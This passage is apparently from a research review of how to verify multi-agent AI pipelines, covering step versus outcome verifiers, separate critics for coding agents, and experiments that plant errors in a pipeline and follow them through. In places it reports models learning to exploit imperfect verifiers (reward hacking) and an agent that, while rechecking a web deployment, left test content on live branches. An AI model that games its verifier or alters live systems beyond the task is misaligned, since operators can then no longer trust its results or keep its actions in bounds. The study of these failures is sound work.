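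These calculations concern judges looking at one finished item. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that extending such voting results to chains, where each agent works from the last one's output, needs new theory. Agents can also share a mistake that comes from the work itself. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using agents in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both the proposer and the verifier accepted it. If a verifier tries to break a claim and fails, that is some evidence for the claim, but it rules out only the attacks the verifier tried.

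The proportion of sound work may also fall as a field advances, a danger that Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call a contamination trap. Their paper, *NOVA*, models a system that generates candidate discoveries, verifies them, stores those it accepts and retrains on the store. If the verifier accepts 80% of genuine discoveries and 1% of invalid ones, and rediscoveries are ignored, then about 10% of what it accepts is invalid when one candidate in ten is genuine. When one in a thousand is genuine, about 93% of what it accepts is invalid. Retraining can then make the system produce more candidates like the invalid ones it accepted. The result depends on genuine discoveries becoming rarer, and Avestimehr and colleagues show that human guidance can counter this by directing the system towards new areas.

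### Choosing the best-scored draft

Many pipelines write several drafts and keep one that the verifier accepts. If one draft in ten is sound, a batch of 100 almost certainly contains a sound one. But a pipeline that uses the 80% verifier and picks at random from the accepted drafts submits a sound one only 31% of the time. Iyengar's formula for this case multiplies the chance that the verifier accepts at least one draft by the share of accepted drafts that are sound, and writing more drafts raises only the first of these.

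A verifier's score reflects both a draft's quality and the verifier's error, so the draft with the highest score is likely to be both good and overrated. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, error accounts for half of the top draft's expected lead in score over the average draft. Picking the top draft still helps in that case because the other half of the lead comes from quality. It stops helping when drafts with a certain kind of fault can outscore every sound draft. For example, a version of the learning-rate project with leaked test images would outscore the clean versions, and the more versions the pipeline tries, the more likely it is that one of them has the leak.

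Experiments are needed to tell which effect dominates. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge's verdict (46% to 49%).

A verifier's error rate also depends on which model produced the work it checks. Across 17 models on a programming benchmark, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early small model, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. The stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right, so they fail fewer tests. A team that upgrades the writing agent therefore needs to measure its verifier's error rate again. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also warns that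 models trained on an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

### Is step-by-step feedback more informative?

Checking each step can show where a fault lies, so many researchers have assumed that feedback on steps is inherently better for learning. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) examine this assumption for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The training data include a reward for every step of an attempt under process supervision, but only the sum of those rewards under outcome supervision.

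Their main theorem concerns a simple procedure. Fit a model of the step rewards so that its sums match the recorded totals, then use it to predict the total reward of a new policy (a rule for choosing actions). Up to a constant factor, the prediction error is at most:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps and n the number of recorded attempts. C measures how much more often the new policy takes any action in any situation than the recorded attempts did. |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Any learning method that needs step rewards can use the fitted ones instead. Outcome supervision may need more data, but the extra amount grows only as a power of H, whereas earlier analyses had suggested it could grow exponentially.

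A two-step example shows why this is possible. Suppose the first step is A or B, the second is C or D, and both first steps lead to the same situation. The totals for AC and BC differ only because of the first step, so comparing them shows how much better A is than B, though nobody scored that step. If the fitted model rated A too high and C too low, the errors could cancel in AC but would show up in AD and BC. The only error that fits every total is adding the same amount to both options' scores at one step and subtracting it from both at the other, which is harmless because it never changes a total.

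The theorem requires several conditions:

- The recorded total is the true total reward.
- The candidate reward models include the true one.
- Past attempts cover the situations and actions that the new policy will meet.
- The attempts are independent, and one policy produced them all before learning began.
- A situation contains everything relevant to what happens next, so attempts with different histories can arrive at the same one.

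Where these conditions hold, step feedback has no large inherent advantage over outcome feedback. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the learning algorithms. They also show that outcome checks can generate step feedback if a system can restart from intermediate points. The system finishes the task many times from each point and measures how much an action improves on the policy's average result. For research, this would mean completing the project many times from every stage.

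Research fails the first condition most seriously, because it rarely has a trustworthy outcome signal. The 77% accuracy in the learning-rate project is a recorded outcome, but leaked test images can raise it while making the work worthless. A system that learns from this number will learn to leak test images, and more data would only reinforce this behavior. A reviewer model's score is no more reliable as a total.

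The other conditions are also doubtful. New research tries to reach situations that past attempts did not cover, and nobody can list a set of reward models that is sure to include one that measures scientific worth. Two projects also seldom reach the same situation by different routes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge a version of this last problem in language models, where each new piece of text is added to everything before it. Every situation then contains its whole history, so past attempts would have to cover entire paths, which can require exponentially more data.

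When the learner gathers its own data, outcome rewards are still almost as good as step rewards under suitable coverage conditions, as Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. But they also construct two-step problems in which a learner with step rewards needs a number of attempts that grows with the square of the problem's dimension, while one with only outcome rewards needs exponentially many. Nothing shows that research resembles these problems, but they rule out a general claim that outcome rewards are always enough.

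All these theorems concern learning from many attempts, but a gate has to judge a single project. Locating a fault is useful there because an agent needs to know what to repair. Experiments are needed to show whether trained step verifiers locate faults well.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for verifiers often rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Formal proofs fit this best, because finding a proof may take years but checking it is mechanical. Avestimehr and colleagues treat this as the case of nearly perfect verification. Programs with tests come next. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that unit tests, which run parts of a program on chosen inputs, are less thorough than proof checkers and can pass wrong code or reject correct code.

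For novelty, by contrast, checking is harder than generating. An agent can produce an idea in seconds, but no search can fully confirm that nobody has published it, because that claim covers the whole literature. Ganesan's auditing agent had the easier task of refuting such a claim, which takes only one earlier paper.

Experimental designs are similarly hard to check. To confirm that a comparison isolates one cause, a checker must think of other causes that could produce the same result, including any the designer overlooked. This takes much the same knowledge as designing the experiment. A checker can still usefully spot familiar faults, such as a missing control. Checking can also take more resources than producing. Testing the learning-rate claim properly, for example, takes far more computing than writing another paper. Avestimehr and colleagues find that when checking takes far more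 resources than generating, verification limits the rate of discovery.

### What gates cost

Ten gates that each pass sound work 95% of the time will stop about four in ten flawless projects at least once. A stop that only leads to a second look delays the project, but if each stop ends a project, the gates reject as many flawless projects as the original errors would have spoiled.

In Iyengar's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, this mattered most with one attempt per task. A verifier that filtered the agent's repairs cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs and there was no other attempt to use instead. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. A research project with a single expensive training run resembles the one-attempt case. However, this scoring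 treats no answer as equal to a wrong one. In research a false paper can be worse than no paper, so strict verifiers are more valuable there than these figures suggest.

Checks and new attempts also draw on the same budget. Iyengar found that when each judge's verdict used as much of that budget as a new answer, requesting the maximum number of verdicts was never the best plan. It fell short of the best plan by 1.7 percentage points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA.

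Adding gates brings diminishing returns even if every gate works as intended. In the ten-stage chain, the first set of gates, with a 75% catch rate and full repair, raises success from 60% to 88%. A second, independent set raises it to 97%, so the same effort adds nine points after the first set added 28. If the second set misses the same errors as the first, success stays at 88%.

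## Experiments comparing checks of steps, checks of answers and separate critics

Researchers first compared step checks with answer checks on mathematics problems, where both are easy to do. A script can compare a final answer with the answer key, and a person can read the working line by line and mark the first mistake. More recent experiments use coding agents, with hidden tests in place of the answer key, and compare the agent's checks of its own work with those of a separate critic.

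### How the two kinds of verifier learn

A trained verifier is usually a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and estimates the probability that the work is correct. Answer verifiers, also called outcome reward models, learn from final answers, while step verifiers, also called process reward models, learn from labels on individual steps. They are called reward models because their scores can also be used as rewards in training.

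Training either verifier starts with a language model writing many solutions to problems with known answers. For the answer verifier, a script checks each final answer against the key and gives every step of that solution the same label. For the step verifier, a person marks the first serious mistake in each solution. The steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.

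Suppose a school has 64 pupils, 16 of them walk there, and the question is what percentage walk. Two invented solutions would receive these labels:

| Step | Label from the answer key | Label from a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Solution 1: the share is 16/64 | Correct | Correct |
| Solution 1: cancelling the 6s leaves 1/4 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Solution 1: 1/4 is 25% | Correct | Incorrect |
| Solution 2: the share is 16/64 | Incorrect | Correct |
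| Solution 2: dividing both numbers by 16 gives 1/4 | Incorrect | Correct |
| Solution 2: 1/4 is 40% | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The right answer is 25%. Solution 1 reaches it by a rule that happens to work for 16/64 but fails for almost any other fraction, yet checking against the answer key labels all its steps as passing. In solution 2, the same check labels two sound steps as failing because of a slip at the end. An answer verifier has to infer from thousands of such labels which kinds of step cause wrong answers. A step verifier gets that information directly, but someone has to pay for the steps to be read and labelled.

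The usual test is best-of-many selection. A model writes many solutions to a new problem, the verifier scores them, and the researchers check whether the top-scoring solution has the right final answer.

### The early results and the dispute over the baseline

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step. For each problem, the system wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a verifier.

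| How the model learned to solve problems | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Answer verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Step verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

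Models rewarded for correct answers got almost as many answers right as models trained by imitation, but more of their correct answers rested on faulty steps. Adding either verifier reduced both answer errors and step errors, by similar amounts. The step-error rates are noisy because they depend on how human ratings are combined. With the answer verifier, the rate is 4.4%, but it falls to 0.6% if two raters must agree on a mistake and rises to 8.3% if one is enough, so the 0.9-point gap between the verifiers means little.

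The answer verifier did surprisingly well at avoiding faulty working without being trained on which steps were wrong. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. In simple arithmetic, checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict the answer, and they caution that the effect may be particular to this dataset. Their design also made a near-tie between the two verifiers more likely, because they had human labels for only 1,560 solutions and so built the step verifier by training the answer verifier a little further.

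The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with far more data and found that step verifiers did clearly better. They used GPT-4 and MATH, a much harder set of problems, and paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Their step verifier scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Its lead over the answer verifier and the majority vote widened as the number of solutions grew. Over this range, overrated solutions evidently hurt the step verifier's results less than the answer verifier's.

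The step verifier still led on 234 questions from newly released exams. It chose a right answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the answer verifier and 61.3% for the majority vote. The answer verifier beat the vote only on questions from mathematics competitions, and did worse than the vote on the school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics.

However, these two verifiers were trained on different data. The step labels came mostly from wrong solutions that earlier versions of the step verifier had rated highly, while the answer verifier was trained on a random sample ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step verifier replaced the human labellers. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large verifier's judgement of each step, its single judgement of the whole solution, and a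 check of the final answer against the key. Step labels worked best. The large verifier's whole-solution judgements came second, ahead of the answer key, because the verifier could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

Step labels can be compared with either a single verdict on each solution or a check against the answer key. Lightman and colleagues prefer the single verdict, because they think MATH has unusually many solutions that reach the right answer by luck, but they leave readers to decide. The single verdict isolates the value of locating the mistake, since it comes from the same judge as the step labels and is only less detailed. A team without step labels would really use the answer key, though. That comparison is also more realistic for research pipelines, because a benchmark score likewise passes work that got its number the wrong way, for example through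 leaked test images.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier near-tie to the amount of data. In their results, a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of answer labels, and step labels do better as their number grows. That explanation is plausible, but the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as a success. Only Uesato and colleagues had people read the working of the chosen solutions.

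### Step verifiers without human step labels

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to avoid the cost of human labels. A common test is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts have marked the first error, if there is one. A verifier must find that step or report that every step is sound. The F1 score combines the verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on sound ones, so that flagging everything earns zero. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues scores 56.5.

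A common automatic method, similar to the restarts that Jia and colleagues analysed, marks a step as good if attempts to finish the solution from that step tend to reach the right answer. It can't catch the cancelled 6s in the example above, because any attempt that continues correctly from 1/4 will reach 25%.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a verifier without using an answer key. They had one language model check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on every step, and trained a smaller model on the resulting labels. This verifier scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on labels from a single check. Giving the labelling model the right answer led to a slightly lower score, 66.4. With the answer available, the model tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to fail sound steps in solutions that ended wrongly.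 Voting also seems to have made the labels more accurate. On 75 solutions that the researchers labelled by hand, the voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, went further and gave no feedback on steps. Their method, TIPS, has a model reason about a solution in writing, label each step, and then give a verdict on the whole. It rewards the model only if that final verdict is right. A model with four billion parameters rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions. The method seems to work because of the written reasoning. In a comparison that started from another version of the model, TIPS reached 77.7 with 3,200 solutions. An older method that also learns from outcomes but writes no reasoning reached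 41.5 with 197,000 solutions, and another of the same kind reached 45.3.

Reinforcement works here because a model that spots the wrong step is more likely to get the verdict right, so the training rewards careful checking as a by-product. Fan and colleagues express this as a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the written reasoning, Y is the set of true step labels, D is the true verdict, and R is what the model has extracted from the solution before it starts reasoning. The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning carries about the steps. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the verdict before the reasoning begins, and h(e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate e. The last term is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if we knew which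 steps were right.

Suppose the verdict is equally likely to go either way (1 bit of uncertainty), the model errs 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and knowing the steps settles the verdict completely (0 bits). The reasoning must then carry at least 1 − 0.29 − 0 = 0.71 bits of information about the steps. In research, however, the steps may not settle the verdict. Every step of the learning-rate project could be correct and the paper could still be worthless because its only baseline was too weak. If knowing the steps left 0.7 bits of uncertainty about whether a project had succeeded, the bound would fall to 0.01 bits, and rewarding good verdicts on whole papers would not ensure that a model had learned to check the steps.

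Results on agent tasks are consistent with this. Fan and colleagues also tested whether the verifiers could find the first error in an agent's work on tasks such as answering questions by searching or serving customers with software tools. The model that gained about 25 points on mathematics gained 5.4 points on these tasks and still missed the first error about half the time. A larger model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

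### When a step score becomes the target

A step verifier is fairly safe to use for picking among finished solutions. Using its scores as rewards is riskier, because training then changes the model writing the solutions in whatever way raises the score. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model directly on combined step scores in *VeriGate*, the scores rose but the share of right answers stayed flat.

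A learned verifier makes this possible in several ways. It inherits the biases of its labels, such as the bias toward the known answer that Rahman and colleagues found. It is also less reliable on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores tracked correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low. Multiplying the step scores can add further distortion. A solution with twenty sound steps, each scored at 0.95, gets only 0.36, and one mistaken low score can give a long, correct argument a low overall score.

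Their remedy, VeriGate, relies on the answer key where possible. In the training method they build on, a model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every solution is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail on all 16 solutions in a group 44% of the time. VeriGate uses step scores only for these all-wrong groups. It also compares each score with the group's average, so a trick that raises every score equally isn't rewarded, though one that fools the verifier about particular steps still could be. Agrawal and colleagues report gains in average accuracy of about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with seven billion.

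The ordering seems sound for research too, because a model's opinion shouldn't override a test run or log that can settle the question. But VeriGate needs an answer key to detect that every attempt has failed, and most research questions have no equivalent.

A verifier that is good at finding errors doesn't necessarily provide a good training signal. Rahman and colleagues trained two verifiers on the voted labels, one of which explained its judgement of each step. That verifier scored slightly lower on ProcessBench, at 65.7 against 67.5. But models trained with its verdicts as rewards averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, against 44.1% with the other verifier and 43.9% with the true answers. The reward was the verifier's final yes or no, so its judgements of individual steps affected training only through that overall verdict.

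### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison of checks on working agents. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, passes it messages and determines when its work is finished. The researchers tested 17 designs with seven coding models. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where agents do jobs on a command line, and SWE-bench Verified, where they repair real software. For 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, human raters compared the results without knowing which design had produced them.

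The designs fall into four layers. The first adds an instruction to check the work to the opening prompt, and the second sends reminders while the agent works. The third reopens the task when the agent tries to finish, either by asking for another check or by flatly rejecting the work. In the fourth, a separate critic with a fresh context inspects the result, runs its own tests and sends back its findings, but cannot change anything itself.

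| Layer | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost relative to no added check | Net preference on visual tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 | −3.2 |
| Reminders during work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 | −3.2 |
| Self-check at completion | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 for designs that reject the work | 2.7 |
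| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 on Terminal-Bench, 1.00 to 1.04 on SWE-bench Verified | 13.2 to 23.8 |

The gains are averages over the seven models. Net preference is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. Critics did best on Terminal-Bench and the visual tasks, and their cost was low because the critic was a cheap model. Rejecting the agent's work cost more and produced smaller gains, so extra computation doesn't explain the result.

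In one task, a critic helped an agent replace a COBOL program. The agent wrote a Python version that passed its own tests. The critic tried a subtraction that went below zero and found that Python wrote a minus sign where the old format had no room for one. The agent reproduced the problem, fixed it and passed the hidden grader. The useful feedback was a failing case that the agent could run. In another task, the critic correctly found that a program did not clean up after a cancelled job, but the agent ran out of time before finishing the fix.

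Reopening the work could also do harm. One agent, asked to recheck a web deployment, ran tests that added content to the live branches and did not remove it. The agent failed the task, which it passed when nobody intervened.

The SWE-bench Verified results are less favourable to critics than the averages suggest. One model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points from critics. The other six gained an average of only 1.9 to 4.8 points, less than the 6.7 they gained from the best completion gate, which rejected the work early. The samples are also small. Each benchmark had roughly 30 tasks, each run three times, so one run of one task can change a model's score by more than a point.

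SWE-bench Verified also has flaws. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. These flaws affect every design, but they still make the designs harder to compare. The tests may reject a correct repair that a critic led an agent to make, and a critic can add little if the model has memorized the solution.

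More review brought diminishing returns on Terminal-Bench. Accuracy was 62.7% with one critic, 65.6% with two rounds of review and 66.1% with four rounds. Four critics reporting together reached 65.8%, at 19% lower cost than four rounds, because the agent revised its work only once. A second round raised one model's accuracy by more than ten points and lowered another's by more than two.

### Should the critic see how the work was done?

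Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the task and the agent's changes, and gave others the full trace as well. They also varied whether the critic worked from the task requirements alone or examined the agent's claims too.

| What the critic works from | Benchmark | Gain, changes only | Gain, with full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | Terminal-Bench | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| Task and agent's claims | Terminal-Bench | 5.9 | 8.4 |
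| Task requirements | SWE-bench Verified | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Task and agent's claims | SWE-bench Verified | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The trace helped on Terminal-Bench, though in one case by less than it appears, because the changes-only critic that examined claims started from a higher baseline than the others. That critic ended at 62.7%, compared with 63.5% for the corresponding critic with the trace. On SWE-bench Verified, the trace helped one design and hurt the other. On visual tasks, the critics without the trace did better, with a net preference of 21.2 points against 13.2, but the gap shrank to about two points when both kinds of critic had to look at the rendered result. The trace raised the critic's own cost on the two coding benchmarks by 29% to 43%.

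Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes. That is reasonable advice for coding, because the critic had full access to the finished program and could test it. Process evidence can still be useful, because a critic that saw only the final script in the learning-rate project would not find out about the nineteen unreported runs. A sensible compromise may be to give the critic the logs and result files but leave out the agent's own account of its work. None of the 17 designs did this.

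There is some reason to distrust the agent's account. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested code-review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the change description both stated what it was supposed to do. In another, an agent assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

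Across ten models, these reviewers used 75% of their turns to read and search, and about 8% to run code. The agent opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. It also ran code more often than the next-best models and, by doing so, found a few bugs that they missed. Yang and colleagues did not test whether forcing a reviewer to run code would help.

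Performance fell by as much as 25.5 points on a company's private code, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the change itself. Research code is probably similar in this way, because whether a line is wrong often depends on what the experiment was meant to test. The benchmark also counts only the bugs that a reviewer finds, so false alarms don't lower the score, even though they can cancel the benefit of a gate.

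### Does the critic have to be a different model?

Eze (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Critique* that a debate between copies of one model is a form of self-critique, because the copies share internal representations and therefore blind spots. Eze builds on studies from 2023 and 2024, by Huang and colleagues and by Stechly and colleagues, which found that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often gave worse answers when asked to try.

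Newer results are more encouraging, though they mostly come from settings with outside feedback. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents that rechecked their own code usually improved a little, but they could run the code and see the results. On one task, after the harness rejected its work, an agent found on its own the same missed case that a separate critic found in another run. Mathematics is a cleaner test of self-checking. When Rahman and colleagues used one model both to write solutions and to check them, voting over 16 checks made a better verifier than a single check (65.1 against 61.8), so repeated checks by the same model add some information. But voting can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time, which is why critics with correlated errors add less than their number suggests.

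Eze's own system has one copy of a model argue for a claim, a second argue against it and a third decide. He compared it, on 40 hypotheses about AI, with an ordinary debate in which the debaters had the same instructions and with a single critic and no debate. The opposing roles produced less similar arguments than the ordinary debate (0.852 against 0.918). But the system reruns any debate whose similarity exceeds 0.85 and tells each side to avoid the other's points, so it partly enforces this result. It marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for the ordinary debate and 20.1% for the single critic. With Eze's system, 21.7% of citations failed to support their claim, against 25.9% with the single critic, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Eze acknowledges that he did not test debates between different models, so the experiment does not settle his main argument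 about shared weights.

In a more direct test, the code-review study by Yang and colleagues merged three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, and separately merged one review from each of three different models. The top five findings from the single-model reviews included 68.0% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a change and 53.6% of those found afterwards. The mixed panel's top five included 66.8% and 52.8%. The mixed panel did better only on the single top finding. Using different models therefore helped little here, but the panel included models that were weaker on some bugs, and a coordinating agent decided which findings to keep and may have dropped good ones.

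The critics in the 17-design comparison start with a fresh context and are usually a different model from the agents they check. Zhang and colleagues used one critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, throughout, so they cannot tell which difference matters more. Two of the coding models came from the same family as the critic, but they did not consistently benefit less from it. They were among the models that gained most on Terminal-Bench, and they gained less than average on SWE-bench Verified. A simple experiment would settle the question by giving the same work to a fresh copy of the agent's own model and to an equally capable model from another developer.

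### How far this carries over to research

The coding results apply most directly to the code stage of a research pipeline. In the learning-rate project, a critic that ran the schedule for a few batches would see the rate change too soon, much as the COBOL critic found the stray minus sign. A critic that only read the script might well miss the bug, even with the right file open.

Research plans are harder to label step by step than mathematical solutions. A step in a solution is right or wrong given the steps before it, so people can label it and a model can learn the pattern. Choosing a constant learning rate as the only baseline is a poor step because the comparison can teach little, not because it contradicts an earlier step, and a labeller would need to know the field to see that. Nobody has collected 800,000 labels of this kind, and specialists would often disagree about them.

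Best-of-many selection also needs many attempts, which a project with one expensive training run doesn't have. In such a project, a step verifier is more useful for catching a bad plan before the run than for choosing among finished results, but none of these experiments measured how well step verifiers catch bad plans.

The visual tasks, on which critics did best, come closest to research because people judged the whole product and no hidden test defined success. But the raters compared each result with a detailed brief, so both they and the critic knew what to look for. The brief for the brick-breaking game, for instance, asked for at least four levels and a persistent high score. A critic of a new research idea has no such list, and none of the experiments in mathematics and coding tested whether the task was worth doing.

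## Experiments that plant an error and follow it through a pipeline

To see what happens to an error that gets past a verifier, researchers insert a known error at one stage of a pipeline, run the later agents as usual, and look for the error in each agent's output. Tests on single solutions and programs don't show this, because they only measure how well a verifier judges one piece of work. A later agent may keep the error, hide it inside a new claim, drop it or repair it. In the learning-rate project, a researcher could change the average accuracy in the results file from 76.1% to 79% and check whether the analysis, the draft and the review still contain the false figure.

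Because the researchers know where the error is, they can run the same project with and without a gate, which isn't possible in a case report. But they choose the kind of error, its size and the stage where it enters, and those choices can favour one defence over another. The method suits correctness better than contribution, because a dull research question has no right version to compare it with, as a wrong number does.

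### From a false cost to approved prose

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted errors in a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent copies figures from company filings, an analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each later agent sees only the previous agent's text, so it cannot consult the filings.

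They illustrate the danger with Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of producing what the company sells. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the report as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". The 8.3% rise implies that the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would have meant a fall of 4%. Because the growth rate and the explanation are both consistent with the false figure, a consistency check would not detect the error.

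The experiment used 140 questions and 346 false numbers. Immediately after the researcher agent finished, a script moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40% and shifted percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined every agent's output. GPT-4o audited it without access to the correct figures, and a script compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

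| Output examined | Errors GPT-4o flagged | Errors the script flagged | Errors at least one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and hardly changed at the reviewer, which edits the text but transforms little. Singh and Pawar conclude that 23.7% of the errors remained undetected in the final reports. That figure may be too high, because a detector can't flag a number that is no longer in the text. In their later experiment, with a different model and no checks, 39% of the planted numbers were missing from the final report. But a growth rate calculated from a false cost can stay in the report after the cost itself is gone, and a search for the planted number would miss it.

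A stronger judge catches more errors but still misses some plausible ones. On the researcher's output, where errors are easiest to see, five models caught between 51.4% and 87.0% of them. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 98% of the false percentages but only 86% of the false dollar amounts, since a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they are. A judge cannot detect a plausible false figure by reasoning alone; it needs the filing. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen3.5-397B would catch only 60% to 65% of errors by the final stage, but they took the rate of decline from other measurements and did not test the model at that stage.

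### Three gates against one check at the end

For their main comparison, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. In the second, a script compared the finished report with the correct figures. In the third, the same kind of script checked the output of the researcher, analyst and writer agents as each one finished, and passed corrections to the next agent.

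| | No check | End check | Gate after every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates made a large difference, and only one of their 266 interventions was a false alarm. However, in 87 of the 266 cases, about a third, the next agent removed the false number without replacing it with the correct one. This is a low fix rate in the compounding model, and it left gaps in the reports, which Singh and Pawar blame for the lower consistency score. The score is only weak evidence that the gates did harm. The model that gave it did not have the filings, so it could not reward accuracy, and the two versions without gates differ by 0.28 points even though the end check could not alter a report.

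### Does timing matter most?

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify." Their design can't establish this, because the end check could detect errors but not correct them. The end check's 2.3-point advantage over no check is probably due to chance. A fair comparison would send the flagged report back to the writer with the correct figures. The script in the earlier experiment flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the finished reports, so much of the information needed for such a correction was still there. A late correction would still take more work, because the growth rate and the explanation have to change along with the cost. That is a good reason to check early, but the experiment did not measure this extra work.

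The experiment's design also favoured the first gate, because every error entered just before it as a raw number that a script could match. In a research pipeline, bugs enter with the code and selective results enter with the analysis, both after the first gate. The experiment therefore supports checking extracted facts before anyone calculates with them, but gives little evidence about where to put a gate against other kinds of error.

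Singh and Pawar also overestimate how many errors the three gates catch together. They multiply the shares of errors that the gates missed (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%) and predict that 10.6% will escape all three, but 23.1% did. The first gate flagged 261 errors and the other two added only five. All three gates used the same script and the same reference values, so a number in a format that the script could not match at the first gate was likely to pass the later ones too.

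Late gates had fewer errors left to find, so the falling catch rates do not mean that these gates miss nearly every error that reaches them. The last column below adjusts for this, assuming that a gate flags only numbers still in the text.

| Position of the gate | Planted numbers still in the text | Flagged, as a share of all planted | Flagged, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
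| After the researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

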